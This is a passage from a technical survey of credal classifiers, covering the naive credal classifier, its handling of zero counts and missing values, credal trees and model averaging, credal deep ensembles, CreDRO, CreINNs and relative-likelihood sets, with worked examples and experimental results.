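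Piatti and colleagues also found a weakness in this compromise. Suppose doctors estimate how common a disease is from a test that sometimes gives false results. The set includes priors that put almost all their probability on nobody being ill. If the test were perfect, a single positive result would rule these out. With an imperfect test, all the positive results could be errors under such a prior, just as all the negative results could be errors under a prior that puts almost all its probability on everyone being ill. The range of probabilities can then stay at 0 to 1 whatever the data, even if the error rate is tiny. Piatti and colleagues conclude that near-ignorance is a doubtful starting point for statistics in practice and suggest somewhat stronger initial beliefs. The naive credal classifier avoids the problem only by assuming that every recorded value is correct.

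The data also don't determine the strength s. As s approaches 0, the model's probability that all the marbles are red approaches 1 after a single red draw. Walley argued for values between 1 and 2. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which deals with components that fail together from a shared cause, calls the usual choice of s = 2 controversial and finds that it makes the model learn too fast when some kind of failure has never occurred.

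Coolen and Augustin, in *Learning from multinomial data*, offer an alternative without s. Their model represents the N observations as lines on a wheel, with lines of the same class next to each other, and assumes that the next observation is equally likely to land in any of the N slices. A slice between two lines of the same class belongs to that class, while a slice between lines of different classes could belong to either. Counts of 3 and 1 then give intervals of 0.5 to 1 and 0 to 0.5. Moral-García, Coolen-Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Imprecise Classification method that weights instances using the error costs*, prefer this model because the best s can differ between datasets. The model still has a built-in degree of caution, since the wheel determines the interval width of 2/N.

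### From counts to a classifier

Zaffalon extended naive Bayes to credal sets in 1999. *Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier* (Zaffalon, 2001) showed how to learn the resulting classifier from data with Walley's model. Each way of distributing the s hypothetical examples over the classes and feature values gives one naive Bayes classifier. The naive credal classifier uses all of them and, by the rule of maximality, returns every class that no other class dominates.

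To test whether flu dominates a cold, the classifier adds the hypothetical patients that are worst for flu. With s = 1, this is one patient who has a cold, a fever and a cough. The scores are then 8/13 × 4/8 × 2/8 = 0.077 for flu and 5/13 × 2/5 × 2/5 = 0.062 for a cold. Flu still scores higher, so the classifier returns flu alone. With s = 2, there are two such patients, and the scores are 0.071 for flu and 0.107 for a cold, so the classifier returns both classes, even though naive Bayes gave flu a probability of 80%. With ten times as many real patients in the same proportions, it returns flu alone for s = 2 as well.

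The prediction for 12 patients with s = 2 is *prior-dependent*, meaning the most probable class changes with the choice of prior. Someone who uses a single prior would have to repeat the analysis with many others to find this out.

The general test is nearly as simple. Let n′ and n″ be the numbers of training examples in the two classes, and let n′ⱼ and n″ⱼ be the numbers that share the new input's value of feature j, for k features. If x is the amount of hypothetical data given to the rival class, the ratio of the two scores in the worst case for that x is

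[(n″ + x) / (n′ + s − x)]ᵏ⁻¹ × ∏ⱼ n′ⱼ / (n″ⱼ + x).

The first class dominates if this ratio is above 1 for every x between 0 and s. The ratio is often lowest at x = s, as in the example, but with many features it can be lowest somewhere between 0 and s. Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, prove that the ratio is a convex function of x whenever the counts n′ⱼ are all above zero, so it has a single lowest point, which a computer can find quickly.

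### Zero counts

If any n′ⱼ is zero, the product is zero. Suppose the clinic also records blood groups, and the new patient has a rare one that none of its 80 flu patients had. Flu then cannot dominate any other diagnosis, however strongly the symptoms point to it. De Campos and colleagues call this the feature problem. The resulting indeterminacy is needless, because naive Bayes can be quite accurate on such inputs.

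They also describe a class problem, which affects classes with no training examples. Suppose the clinic's list of diseases includes measles, but none of the clinic's 120 patients had it. With s = 2, the worst case for flu is two hypothetical measles patients with all the new patient's features. Measles then scores 2/122 however many features there are. Flu scores 10/122 on fever and cough, but three more symptoms that each affect half of the flu patients would lower this to 1.25/122. The classifier would then keep measles in its answer.

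One remedy is to remove the most extreme priors. De Campos and colleagues mix the set of priors with the uniform prior of naive Bayes, so that no feature value can have a probability of exactly zero within a class. On a small dataset about stored squash, a mixture with 5% of the uniform prior raised the share of single-class predictions from 32% to 42%. It also separated easy and hard inputs better. Naive Bayes was 80% accurate where the new classifier predicted one class and 56% accurate where it predicted several, compared with 70% and 64% for the original. But the result again depends on how one lists the classes and feature values. The user must also choose how much to mix, since more mixing gives more single-class predictions but lower accuracy on them.

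A second remedy is to train only on the examples most similar to the new input. The "lazy" version starts with the 25 nearest examples and adds 20 at a time until one class dominates or the data run out. Across 36 datasets, its discounted accuracy was higher than the original's on 19 and lower on 6. That measure gives little credit for naming several classes, and the lazy version is designed to name fewer. But it was also more accurate on large datasets where both versions nearly always named one class, so part of the gain doesn't come from naming fewer classes.

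### Missing values

Real records also have gaps, and most classifiers skip them. This is safe if the values are *missing at random*, meaning the chance of a gap doesn't depend on the missing value, as when a sensor breaks down. De Campos and colleagues give an example where it isn't safe. Six people vote, three for the left and three for the right, but two of the right-wing voters refuse to tell a pollster how they voted. Skipping the gaps puts the right's share of the vote at 1/4. Filling them in every possible way gives a range from 1/6 to 1/2, which includes the true share. The incomplete data can't show which treatment is appropriate, because the evidence would be in the missing values.

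Corani and Zaffalon designed NCC2, the second version of the naive credal classifier, to ignore missing values in features that the user declares missing at random and to consider every completion of the others. The user can make different declarations for the training data and the inputs to classify. Zaffalon and Miranda (2009), in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, develop the general rule behind this and illustrate it with a medical network in which five yes-or-no facts about a patient are missing. If nothing is known about why they are missing, all 32 completions must be considered. If three of the facts are missing at random, only four completions remain, and if background knowledge rules out two of those, two remain.

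The number of possible completions grows exponentially with the number of missing values, but NCC2 doesn't have to list them. When values are missing from the training data, the worst case for a class is that none of its missing values match the new input and all of its rival's do. NCC2 therefore uses the lowest possible counts for the class and the highest possible counts for its rival. Missing values in the new input require more computation, but the time still grows only roughly with the square of the number of features.

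### What the experiments found

Corani and Zaffalon tested NCC2 with s = 1 on 18 complete datasets from a public repository, using half of each for training and half for testing. They deleted values either randomly or selectively. For random deletion, they removed 5% of all feature values. For selective deletion, they split each feature's possible values into two halves and deleted 5% of the first half in training and 5% of the second half in testing. They repeated each experiment 100 times. In the table, "committed" means that NCC2 named a single class.

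| Deletion | Treatment of gaps | NCC2 committed | Naive Bayes accuracy where NCC2 committed | Naive Bayes accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ignore | 91.1% | 83.2% | 48.4% |
| Random | Every completion | 33.0% | 92.2% | 74.2% |
| Selective | Ignore | 91.1% | 83.5% | 48.0% |
| Selective | Every completion | 49.4% | 90.4% | 71.3% |

Naive Bayes had an overall accuracy of about 81%, which conceals the difference between the last two columns. The drop occurred on every dataset. When NCC2 commits, it almost always gives the same answer as naive Bayes, so its advantage lies entirely in the cases where it hedges. When it ignored gaps, it named 2.6 classes on average in those cases and included the true one 84% of the time. (These two figures are for datasets with more than two classes, which had 8.8 on average.)

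NCC2 was much more cautious when it considered every completion of the missing data. When it returned more than one class, it returned five or six, and it did so on many inputs that naive Bayes classified correctly. On a dataset of printed letters with random deletion, it predicted a single letter only 13% of the time and otherwise returned about 19 of the 26. One reason for the caution is that NCC2 allows a missing entry to have had any value, while the selective deletion applied to only half of the possible values. More missing data can make single-class predictions very rare. On one dataset, tripling the deletion rate to 15% reduced their share from 54% to 1%. Removing redundant features brought it back to 10%, and treating missing values in half of the remaining features as missing at random raised it to 58.5%.

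Another experiment shows when this caution is worthwhile. The classifiers had to predict the party of members of the US Congress from three votes. Corani and Zaffalon hid two of the votes for a typical group from one party in the training data and for a typical group from the other party in the test data, which made the two groups look identical. Naive Bayes was right on 71% of the test cases, although cross-validation on the training data had estimated 88%. NCC2, when it considered every possible completion of the missing votes, predicted a single party for 55% of the test cases and was right on 99% of those. On the rest, naive Bayes was right 37% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The deletion was designed to mislead the classifier, but the result shows that a standard accuracy check can miss the problem.

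Zero counts and missing values can together make NCC2 uninformative. In a dataset on eucalyptus trees, 35 test cases lacked a value for the feature "vigour". Each of the five classes had some level of vigour that never occurred with it in the training data, so for any class, some way of filling in the missing value made its score zero. NCC2 returned all five classes for all 35 cases, though naive Bayes classified every one correctly. When Corani and Zaffalon replaced the missing value with a set of five of the seven possible levels, NCC2 returned only the correct class for 32 of the cases. Such partial information is often available in practice. For example, a doctor who skips a second test because the first was negative has a good idea of what the second would have shown.

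Rejecting inputs for which naive Bayes assigns a low probability to its chosen class would be a simpler way to hedge, but it would catch only some of the same cases, even though the two kinds of doubt often occur together. Naive Bayes gave its chosen class a probability above 90% for 62% of the inputs in the 18 datasets. When NCC2 ignored values missing at random, it hedged on 1.5% of these confident cases. Naive Bayes was right on only 54% of the cases where NCC2 hedged, compared with 94% of the other confident cases. De Campos and colleagues report a similar result for 4,500 images of 24 textures such as carpet and wood. About 5% of the predictions were prior-dependent, and naive Bayes was right on 56% of those, though it gave its chosen texture a probability above 90% in half of them. The credal classifier named 2.4 textures on average for these images and included the right one 85% of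 the time.

### Trees and averages of models

Credal decision trees, which Abellán and Moral introduced in 2003, also use the imprecise Dirichlet model, but to choose how to split the data. A decision tree sorts examples by testing one feature at a time. An ordinary tree uses the test that leaves the classes in each branch as unmixed as possible, measured by Shannon entropy. A credal tree computes the credal set for each branch and uses the largest entropy in it. With s = 2, a branch with counts of 3 and 1 has an ordinary entropy of 0.81 bits, but its credal set includes equal class probabilities, so its largest entropy is 1 bit. For counts of 300 and 100, the largest entropy is 0.82 bits. This makes a credal tree less likely to use tests that seem to separate the classes on the basis of a few examples. These trees can still predict a single class, in which case the credal set affects only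 how the tree grows.

Dropping the naive assumption splits the data further, which makes the counts smaller. De Campos and colleagues discuss a credal version of a network in which each feature may depend on one other feature besides the class. The ordinary version of this network usually beats naive Bayes, but the credal version often does worse than the naive credal classifier on discounted accuracy because many more of its counts are zero.

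Credal model averaging applies the idea to whole models. With k features, there are 2ᵏ subsets that a classifier could use, each giving a different model. Bayesian model averaging weights these models by their posterior probabilities, which depend on a prior over the models. The credal version replaces this prior with a set of priors. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* gives every model a prior probability of at least 0.01 so that the classifier can still learn from data. De Campos and colleagues summarize tests of credal averaging on 31 datasets. The single-prior average was right on 86% of safe inputs and 54% of prior-dependent ones. The credal version returned a single class for 77% of inputs. For the rest, it returned about a third of the classes, and these included the true class 90% of the time.

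A set of priors can also represent the opinions of experts who disagree. For the marmot study, *Credal Model Averaging for classification* collected three experts' estimates of the probability that each of six terrain features mattered. For slope, one expert gave a range of 0.70 to 0.95 and another gave 0.05 to 0.10. The midpoint of their combined range is 0.5, which could be mistaken for a considered judgement, whereas the credal version keeps the whole range from 0.05 to 0.95. With all 9,429 plots of land as training data, every prior in the set led to the conclusion that slope matters. For the curvature of the ground, the upper probability that it matters was 0.39 when the set of priors represented near-ignorance, but 0.03 when it used the experts' ranges.

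### Recent versions

Moral-García and colleagues adapt the naive credal classifier to errors of unequal cost, such as mistaking COVID-19 for flu in a frail patient. Their method gives more weight to training examples from classes that are costly to miss, and uses the wheel model, which doesn't require choosing s. Compared with an earlier cost-sensitive version, it predicted a single class less often, but those predictions had lower error costs. Its predictions of several classes contained fewer classes but had higher error costs. Its overall performance was equal or significantly better.

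Both methods give up some precision to run faster. They compute a separate interval for each class by multiplying the bounds for its features, and then compare the intervals. In the example with 12 patients and s = 1, this gives flu a lower score of 8/13 × 4/9 × 2/9 = 0.0608 and a cold an upper score of 0.0615. Because the intervals overlap, the classifier would return both classes, while the exact test returns flu alone. The shortcut counts the one hypothetical patient twice, once as a flu patient without the symptoms and once as a cold patient with them.

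*Credal discrete classifier* (Chen, Gilet and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that divides the possible inputs into a limited number of profiles and estimates the probability of each profile within each class. It represents uncertainty about these estimates with belief functions, which can assign probability to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. Each decision therefore has a range of expected losses, and the classifier can return several classes when these ranges don't single out one. The method is meant to handle flawed data and conditions that change after training, problems that more data of the same kind would not fix. On several benchmark datasets, it often matched or outperformed classifiers that always return one class.

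*Cautious classifier ensembles for set-valued decision-making* (Zhang, Quost and Masson, 2025) combines the probability intervals of many classifiers into one cautious prediction, for applications where a wrong decision has serious consequences.

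## Neural networks that give each class a probability interval

The naive credal classifier computes its intervals from counts, which a neural network doesn't keep. A network has millions of weights, and many different settings of them fit the training data about equally well. Researchers often check how much the choice of weights affects predictions by using a *deep ensemble*, a group of networks that start from different random weights and train separately on the same data. An ordinary ensemble averages the networks' predictions. Some recent methods instead turn the predictions into a credal set, while others train each network to output a probability interval for every class. Kaizheng Wang, a researcher at KU Leuven, led the work on several methods of both kinds.

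### Intervals from disagreement

The *credal wrapper* needs no new training. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, build an interval set from the lowest and highest probabilities in the ensemble's predictions. Their example has three predictors of the weather:

| | Rainy | Sunny | Cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|
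| Predictor 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Predictor 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Predictor 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Lower probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Upper probability | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Intersection probability | 0.325 | 0.2875 | 0.3875 |

Each predictor is fairly confident, but their predictions contradict each other. As with Nguyen's split ensemble, this disagreement is visible in the intervals, which are 0.5 or 0.6 wide, but not in the average.

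Averaging the predictions of an ordinary ensemble removes their disagreement from the result, but a user can still measure it separately. The usual score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is about 0.35 bits here, and would be 0 if the predictors agreed. The entropy difference of the interval set is about 0.43 bits.

Most applications need a single class in the end, and the wrapper uses the *intersection probability* to choose one. This starts every class at its lower probability and moves each one the same fraction α of the way up its interval, with α chosen so that the results add up to 1:

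pₖ = lowerₖ + α(upperₖ − lowerₖ), where α = (1 − sum of lower probabilities) / (sum of widths).

In the example, the lower probabilities add up to 0.4 and the widths to 1.6, so α is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375 and the answer is "cloudy". The argument for the rule is that there is no reason to treat one class's interval differently from another's. Using the midpoints of the intervals would be simpler, but they usually don't add up to 1 (here they add up to 1.2).

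The intersection probability uses only the lowest and highest probabilities the networks give each class, so it ignores how many networks make each prediction. Suppose four networks predict (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and a fifth predicts (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The average gives the first class 0.66 and the second 0.24, but the intersection probability gives both 0.45. Wang and colleagues worry about averages that are confidently wrong when only a minority of the networks is right, and the rule protects against that. However, a fifth network that made the same prediction because it trained badly would affect the result just as much.

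*Credal ensembling*, the method that Nguyen applied to random forests, removes such outliers by discarding the predictions furthest from a central one, such as the average. If we discard one of the three weather predictors by squared distance, we remove the third, and the upper probability of rain drops from 0.7 to 0.2. That helps if the third predictor was faulty, but if it was the only good one, the set now excludes the right answer.

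Neural networks in an ensemble may disagree too little to begin with. Löhr and colleagues found that credal ensembling gave small sets with low coverage whatever fraction they discarded, and they argue that separately trained networks tend to cluster around the best-fitting one. Gillis and Trappenberg describe related work by Kirsch (2025) on large models, in which supposedly independent networks can behave like a much smaller ensemble. A wrapper's intervals would then be narrow because the networks are similar, not because the data leave little uncertainty.

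*Credal Bayesian deep learning*, by Caprio and colleagues, uses several priors to produce a range of predictions, much as the naive credal classifier does. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, which training updates from a prior to a posterior. Caprio and colleagues train under several priors, sample networks from each posterior, and take the convex hull of their predictions. This takes about as much computation as an ensemble of Bayesian networks and has the same training difficulties. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) compare networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They report that the individual Bayesian networks classified about 87% of test images correctly, against 94% for the ordinary networks that a credal wrapper would use.

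### Training a network to output intervals

In *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues change the last layer of each network so that it outputs its own intervals, rather than relying on disagreement between networks. Each class has two output nodes instead of the usual one for its score. One gives the midpoint of a score interval, and the other gives half the interval's length, which an activation function keeps from being negative.

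The scores then have to become probabilities. For the resulting intervals to define a credal set, no lower probability may exceed its upper probability, the lower probabilities must add up to at most 1, and the upper ones to at least 1. Ordinary networks use the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. Applying it separately to the lower and the upper scores can fail, as an example from the paper shows:

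| Class | Score interval | Softmax of lower scores | Softmax of upper scores | Interval SoftMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 to 0 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| B | 0 to 1 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| C | 1 to 3 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.55 to 0.90 |

For A and B, the supposed lower probability is above the upper one, because C's upper score is so high that it takes probability away from the others.

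Interval SoftMax, in the last column, avoids this by varying one class at a time. To get the bounds for a class, it uses that class's lower or upper score but keeps every other class at its midpoint:

lowerᵢ = exp(lower scoreᵢ) / [exp(lower scoreᵢ) + Σ exp(midpointₖ)],

where the sum runs over the other classes. The upper probability has the upper score in place of the lower one. The ordinary softmax of the midpoints always lies between these bounds, and since it adds up to 1, the credal set can't be empty.

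Some of the bounds may still be unreachable. The probabilities of A and B sum to between 0.15 and 0.35, so the probability of C must be between 0.65 and 0.85. The method therefore tightens the intervals to these *reachable* bounds before using them.

### The loss function

A network learns by reducing a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true class. A credal network's loss has two parts. The first is the cross-entropy of the upper probabilities, averaged over the whole batch of training examples. The second is the cross-entropy of the lower probabilities, averaged over only the hardest fraction δ of the batch, which are the examples where the true class has the smallest lower probability. With the default δ of 0.5 and a batch of 128 images, the second part uses 64 images.

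The second part comes from *distributionally robust optimization*, which trains a model for the worst case over a range of possible data distributions instead of assuming that future data will resemble the training data. The hardest examples represent unusual inputs that might become more common later. The upper probability is meant to be an optimistic estimate, which assumes that future data will resemble the training data, and the lower probability a pessimistic one. The gap between them should show how much the prediction depends on that assumption.

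Unlike the wrapper, an ensemble of five such networks averages their intervals for each class. If one network gives a class an interval of 0.8 to 0.9 and another gives it 0.1 to 0.2, the average is 0.45 to 0.55, which is as narrow as each original interval. Taking the extremes would give 0.1 to 0.9. Wang and colleagues average because they regard differences between training runs as noise, and want to leave only doubt about future data. They also tried the extremes, which widened the sets on every dataset and made out-of-distribution detection less stable. But such strong disagreement between networks is surely a reason for doubt, and the averaged interval doesn't show it.

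Credal deep ensembles predict the class with either the highest reachable lower probability (the Gamma-maximin rule) or the highest reachable upper probability. They don't use the intersection probability, though later comparisons have applied it to them.

### Accuracy, calibration and cost

Wang and colleagues compared ensembles of five credal networks with ensembles of five ordinary ones, all using the ResNet50 architecture. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000. Calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better:

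| | Ordinary ensemble | Credal, highest lower probability | Credal, highest upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 93.32% | 93.75% | 93.74% |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 75.80% | 79.54% | 79.65% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.92% | 78.41% | 78.51% |
| CIFAR-10 calibration error | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-100 calibration error | 0.039 | 0.037 | 0.027 |
| ImageNet calibration error | 0.242 | 0.593 | 0.169 |

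The credal ensembles were more accurate on all three datasets, by a wide margin on CIFAR-100. Calibration is harder to compare because the measure needs one confidence value per prediction. The paper uses the lower probability for the cautious rule and the upper probability for the optimistic one. The calibration figure of 0.593 on ImageNet means that the lower probabilities were far below the actual accuracy, as one would expect from a pessimistic bound, so it is not obviously a fault.

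Part of the accuracy gain may come from the training schedule. On ImageNet, the credal networks trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and the ordinary ones for three, with a learning rate ten times lower. With another architecture, ViT Base, the credal networks trained for 40 epochs and the ordinary ones for 25. The schedule can't explain the whole gain, since with a third architecture, VGG16, both kinds trained for 20 epochs and the credal ensembles were still more accurate, at 87.9% against 85.5%. But in the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, which trained every method for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, individual credal networks and ordinary ones were equally accurate, at about 94%.

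Ordinary ensembles trained only on the hardest half of each batch did worse than normal, with 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and 68.3% on CIFAR-100, so the gain doesn't come from the focus on hard examples alone.

These networks need little extra computation. On ImageNet, doubling the output layer increased the number of parameters from 25.6 to 27.6 million and the time per image from 5.5 to 5.7 milliseconds. Training at first took 74 seconds per epoch instead of 16, which the paper attributes to unoptimized code. In the 2026 comparison, training five credal networks took only 8% longer than training five ordinary ones, which supports this explanation.

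All these methods need extra computation to find the entropy difference, because they must search the credal set for its most and least uncertain members. When there are many classes, credal deep ensembles keep the most probable ones and merge the rest into one, which reduces ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 20. Merging makes the search manageable but underestimates the uncertainty. The search time also depends on the shape of the set. On the same test images, the search took 308 seconds with the convex-hull sets of credal ensembling and 124 seconds with the wrapper's interval sets.

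### Do the two bounds become one?

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) takes the calibration and out-of-distribution results as confirmation that credal deep ensembles capture epistemic uncertainty more faithfully than ordinary ensembles. Neither test checks whether the sets contain the true distribution. Löhr and colleagues tested this on sentence pairs, CIFAR-10 images and MRI scans that many people had labelled, and found that the sets were nearly single points, with high efficiency but low coverage. They attribute this to the loss function making the lower probability converge to the upper one.

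The formula largely supports them. Both parts of the loss fall as the network gives the true class more probability, and neither rewards a low lower probability. The total is lowest when the lower and upper probabilities are both 1.

The effect on the width is easiest to see from the half-length h of the true class's score interval. Let L and U be the lower and upper probability of the true class. If h increases slightly, the upper part of the loss changes at a rate of −(1 − U), so this part favours wider intervals. For the hard examples, the lower part changes at a rate of (1 − L)/δ, which favours narrower ones. (These rates use natural logarithms.) If δ were 1, every example would count as hard, and the two rates would add up to

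(1 − L) − (1 − U) = U − L.

This is positive whenever the interval has any width, so training would keep shrinking it. Wang and colleagues observed this collapse at δ = 1. With a smaller δ, the interval still shrinks on the hard examples, because (1 − L)/δ is even larger. It can widen only on the easy ones, where the tendency to widen weakens as U approaches 1.

Interval SoftMax uses only the midpoints of the other classes, so their half-lengths don't affect the loss on an example. Any interval width on an unfamiliar input is therefore a by-product of how the network generalizes.

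Still, the collapse is not inevitable. Wang and colleagues report the average entropy difference for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the maximum for ten classes is 3.32 bits:

| δ | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.356 | 1.609 |
| 0.625 | 0.061 | 0.245 |
| 0.875 | 0.057 | 0.259 |
| 0.969 | 0.022 | 0.157 |

At the default setting, the sets for unfamiliar images are much larger than single points. The intervals on ImageNet must also have been wide, because the calibration errors of the two bounds differed so much (0.593 and 0.169). Those networks had only five epochs of further training, while Löhr and colleagues trained theirs for 200 to 300. Longer training gives the bounds more time to converge, which may explain why the two groups saw such different sets, though neither tested this.

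In the table, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.625 cuts the entropy difference to about a sixth, and the data don't determine which value is right. They don't determine the strength s in the imprecise Dirichlet model either, but s at least stands for a known number of hypothetical observations. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher at 0.625 than at 0.5, so someone who tuned δ for accuracy would get much narrower sets. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no coverage guarantee.

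### The 2026 successor

Wang's group came closest to a reply with CreDRO, which it introduced in 2026. The group's experiments add to the case against the older method, credal deep ensembles. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the ensembles' intervals were about ten times narrower than CreDRO's, so narrow that the software had difficulty computing the entropy difference.

CreDRO goes back to ordinary networks with one output per class and, like the wrapper, takes each class's interval from the lowest and highest probabilities in an ensemble. Unlike the wrapper, it trains each network on a different fraction of the hardest examples. With five networks and batches of 128 images, the first network learns from the 64 hardest images in each batch, the next three from the hardest 80, 96 and 112, and the last from all 128. The networks therefore reflect different assumptions about how much future data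 will differ from the training data, and the intervals show how much the prediction depends on the assumption.

This removes the problem with the loss function, because a network with one output per class has no pair of bounds that could merge. The networks could still end up too similar if they all fitted the training data almost perfectly. CreDRO also works with training labels that are themselves probability distributions, which the older loss can't handle because its bounds don't add up to 1.

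With 20 networks on CIFAR-10, the average prediction was right on 96.4% of test images and had a calibration error of 0.0038, compared with 95.7% and 0.0051 for an ordinary ensemble. Varying the smallest fraction between 0.5 and 0.9 made little difference to out-of-distribution detection, although smaller values generally gave wider intervals.

Because the hardest examples may often just be mislabelled, Wang and colleagues tested the method after giving 20% of the training images random wrong labels. The network that learned only from the hardest half of each batch classified 85.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 83.8% for the network that learned from everything. They attribute this to wrong labels producing erratic losses, while genuinely unusual images stay hard throughout training. Concentrating on a random selection of examples worked less well, averaging 82.7% across the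 five networks, compared with 84.7% for CreDRO.

The most realistic test used Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes in which the classifier must find tumour tissue. The training images came from three Dutch medical centres that use one brand of scanner, and the test images came from two centres that use other brands. Wang and colleagues drew accuracy-rejection curves with interval width as the uncertainty score, and CreDRO did best. With credal deep ensembles, accuracy fell as the rejection rate rose, so the method was rejecting images it would have classified correctly and keeping ones it got wrong. The lower bounds in credal deep ensembles were supposed to account for shifts such as a change of scanner, so this result is more damaging than a low score on another benchmark.

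But CreDRO's advantage on such tests doesn't establish that its sets contain the true distribution. For a tumour classifier, wide intervals on the images that a doctor should check may be enough. Someone who wants to use the bounds themselves, for example to decide whether the lower probability of a tumour justifies a biopsy, would need evidence of how often the sets contain the true distribution.

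### Intervals for the weights

*Credal-set interval neural networks*, or CreINNs, use a range for each weight instead of a single number, and pass ranges from layer to layer. For example, multiplying an input of 2 by a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 gives a result between 0.8 and 1.2. *CreINNs* (Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues, 2024) proves that any ordinary network formed by picking one value from each weight's range makes a prediction within the final probability intervals. Interval SoftMax comes from this paper. The training loss is the cross-entropy of the intersection probability, which also determines the predicted class. The ranges can grow uncontrollably in deep networks, so the method rescales their midpoints and half-lengths between layers.

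On CIFAR-10, a single CreINN classified 84.2% of images correctly, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary network, but took 4.56 times as long per image. Two standard kinds of Bayesian network were less accurate and took 120 to 133 times as long. A faster Bayesian method, which adds a distribution to the output of an already trained network, was more accurate than the CreINN, at 85.7%, and took only 1.38 times as long as the ordinary network. On chest X-rays, rejecting images by epistemic uncertainty worked less well with an ensemble of CreINNs than with an ordinary deep ensemble. Unlike these other methods, CreINNs can accept ranges as inputs, such as a photograph whose brightness is known only within limits.

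### Probabilities for groups of classes

Random-set networks assign probability to groups of classes as well as to single classes. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *Random-Set Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a die whose faces 1 and 2 are covered. A covered face comes up a third of the time, so an observer can assign 1/3 to "1 or 2" without dividing it between them. Suppose a network assigns 0.5 to class A, 0.1 to class C, and 0.4 to "A or B". The probability of A is then between 0.5 and 0.9, that of B is between 0 and 0.4, and that of C is exactly 0.1. To choose one class, the method splits each group's probability equally among its members, which gives 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C.

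With N classes there are 2ᴺ possible groups, so the network uses only a limited number. The method selects the groups of classes, such as cars and trucks, that overlap most in an ordinary trained network's representation of the training images. During training, the target is 1 for every group that contains the true class and 0 for every other group. The network can therefore learn that an image shows some kind of vehicle even when it can't learn which kind. In one example, an ordinary network classified a slightly altered image of a handwritten 3 as "4" with 97% confidence, while the random-set network predicted "3 or 6" with 48%. Because the number of groups is limited, the network can't assign probability directly to a group of classes that didn't overlap in the training data.

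### Sets of evidential predictions

An evidential network estimates second-order uncertainty in a single model by outputting a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. However, the training data contain no correct answer for how spread out this distribution should be. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Juergens and colleagues in which the resulting confidence bounds differed substantially from the variation that would come from retraining on newly collected data. Credal evidential classifiers, which date from December 2025, replace the single evidential prediction with a credal set of them. This adds further caution, but each member of the set still comes from an evidential network, so the same doubt about how it learns its spread applies.

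## Keeping every network that fits the data almost as well as the best

The methods so far determine only indirectly which models are plausible enough for the credal set. The choice depends on the strength of the hypothetical data in the naive credal classifier, and on which networks the training runs happen to produce in an ensemble. A direct rule, based on relative likelihood, is to keep every model that fits the training data nearly as well as the best one.

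### Six heads in ten tosses

The likelihood of a model is the probability that it gives to the observed data. Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. If its probability of heads is p, the likelihood of that sequence is

p⁶(1 − p)⁴.

The likelihood is highest at p = 0.6, where it is about 0.00119. For a fair coin it is 1/1024, or about 0.00098. The *relative likelihood* of a model is its likelihood divided by the best model's, so the fair coin has a relative likelihood of about 0.82.

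A threshold α determines which models count as plausible. A threshold of 0.9 excludes the fair coin, while a threshold of 0.8 admits it:

| Threshold α | Plausible biases after 6 heads in 10 | Plausible biases after 600 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 to 0.67 | 0.593 to 0.607 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 to 0.70 | 0.590 to 0.610 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 to 0.84 | 0.572 to 0.628 |

Löhr and colleagues use a version of this example in which the coin is fair, so the stricter threshold gives a narrower interval that excludes the true probability of 1/2.

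For a classifier, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct labels of all the training examples. The plausible models are those with

likelihood of the model / likelihood of the best model ≥ α,

and the credal set for a new input comes from the predictions of all these models. A model that passes a threshold of 0.9 also passes one of 0.8, so lowering α can only add models. Each class's lower probability then falls or stays the same, and its upper probability rises or stays the same. At α = 1 only the best model is left. As α approaches 0, the set takes in every model that doesn't rule out the data completely.

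The rule needs no prior and avoids belief inertia. If a coin that is either fair or two-headed lands heads ten times, "fair" has a relative likelihood of 1/1024, so any threshold above 0.001 excludes it.

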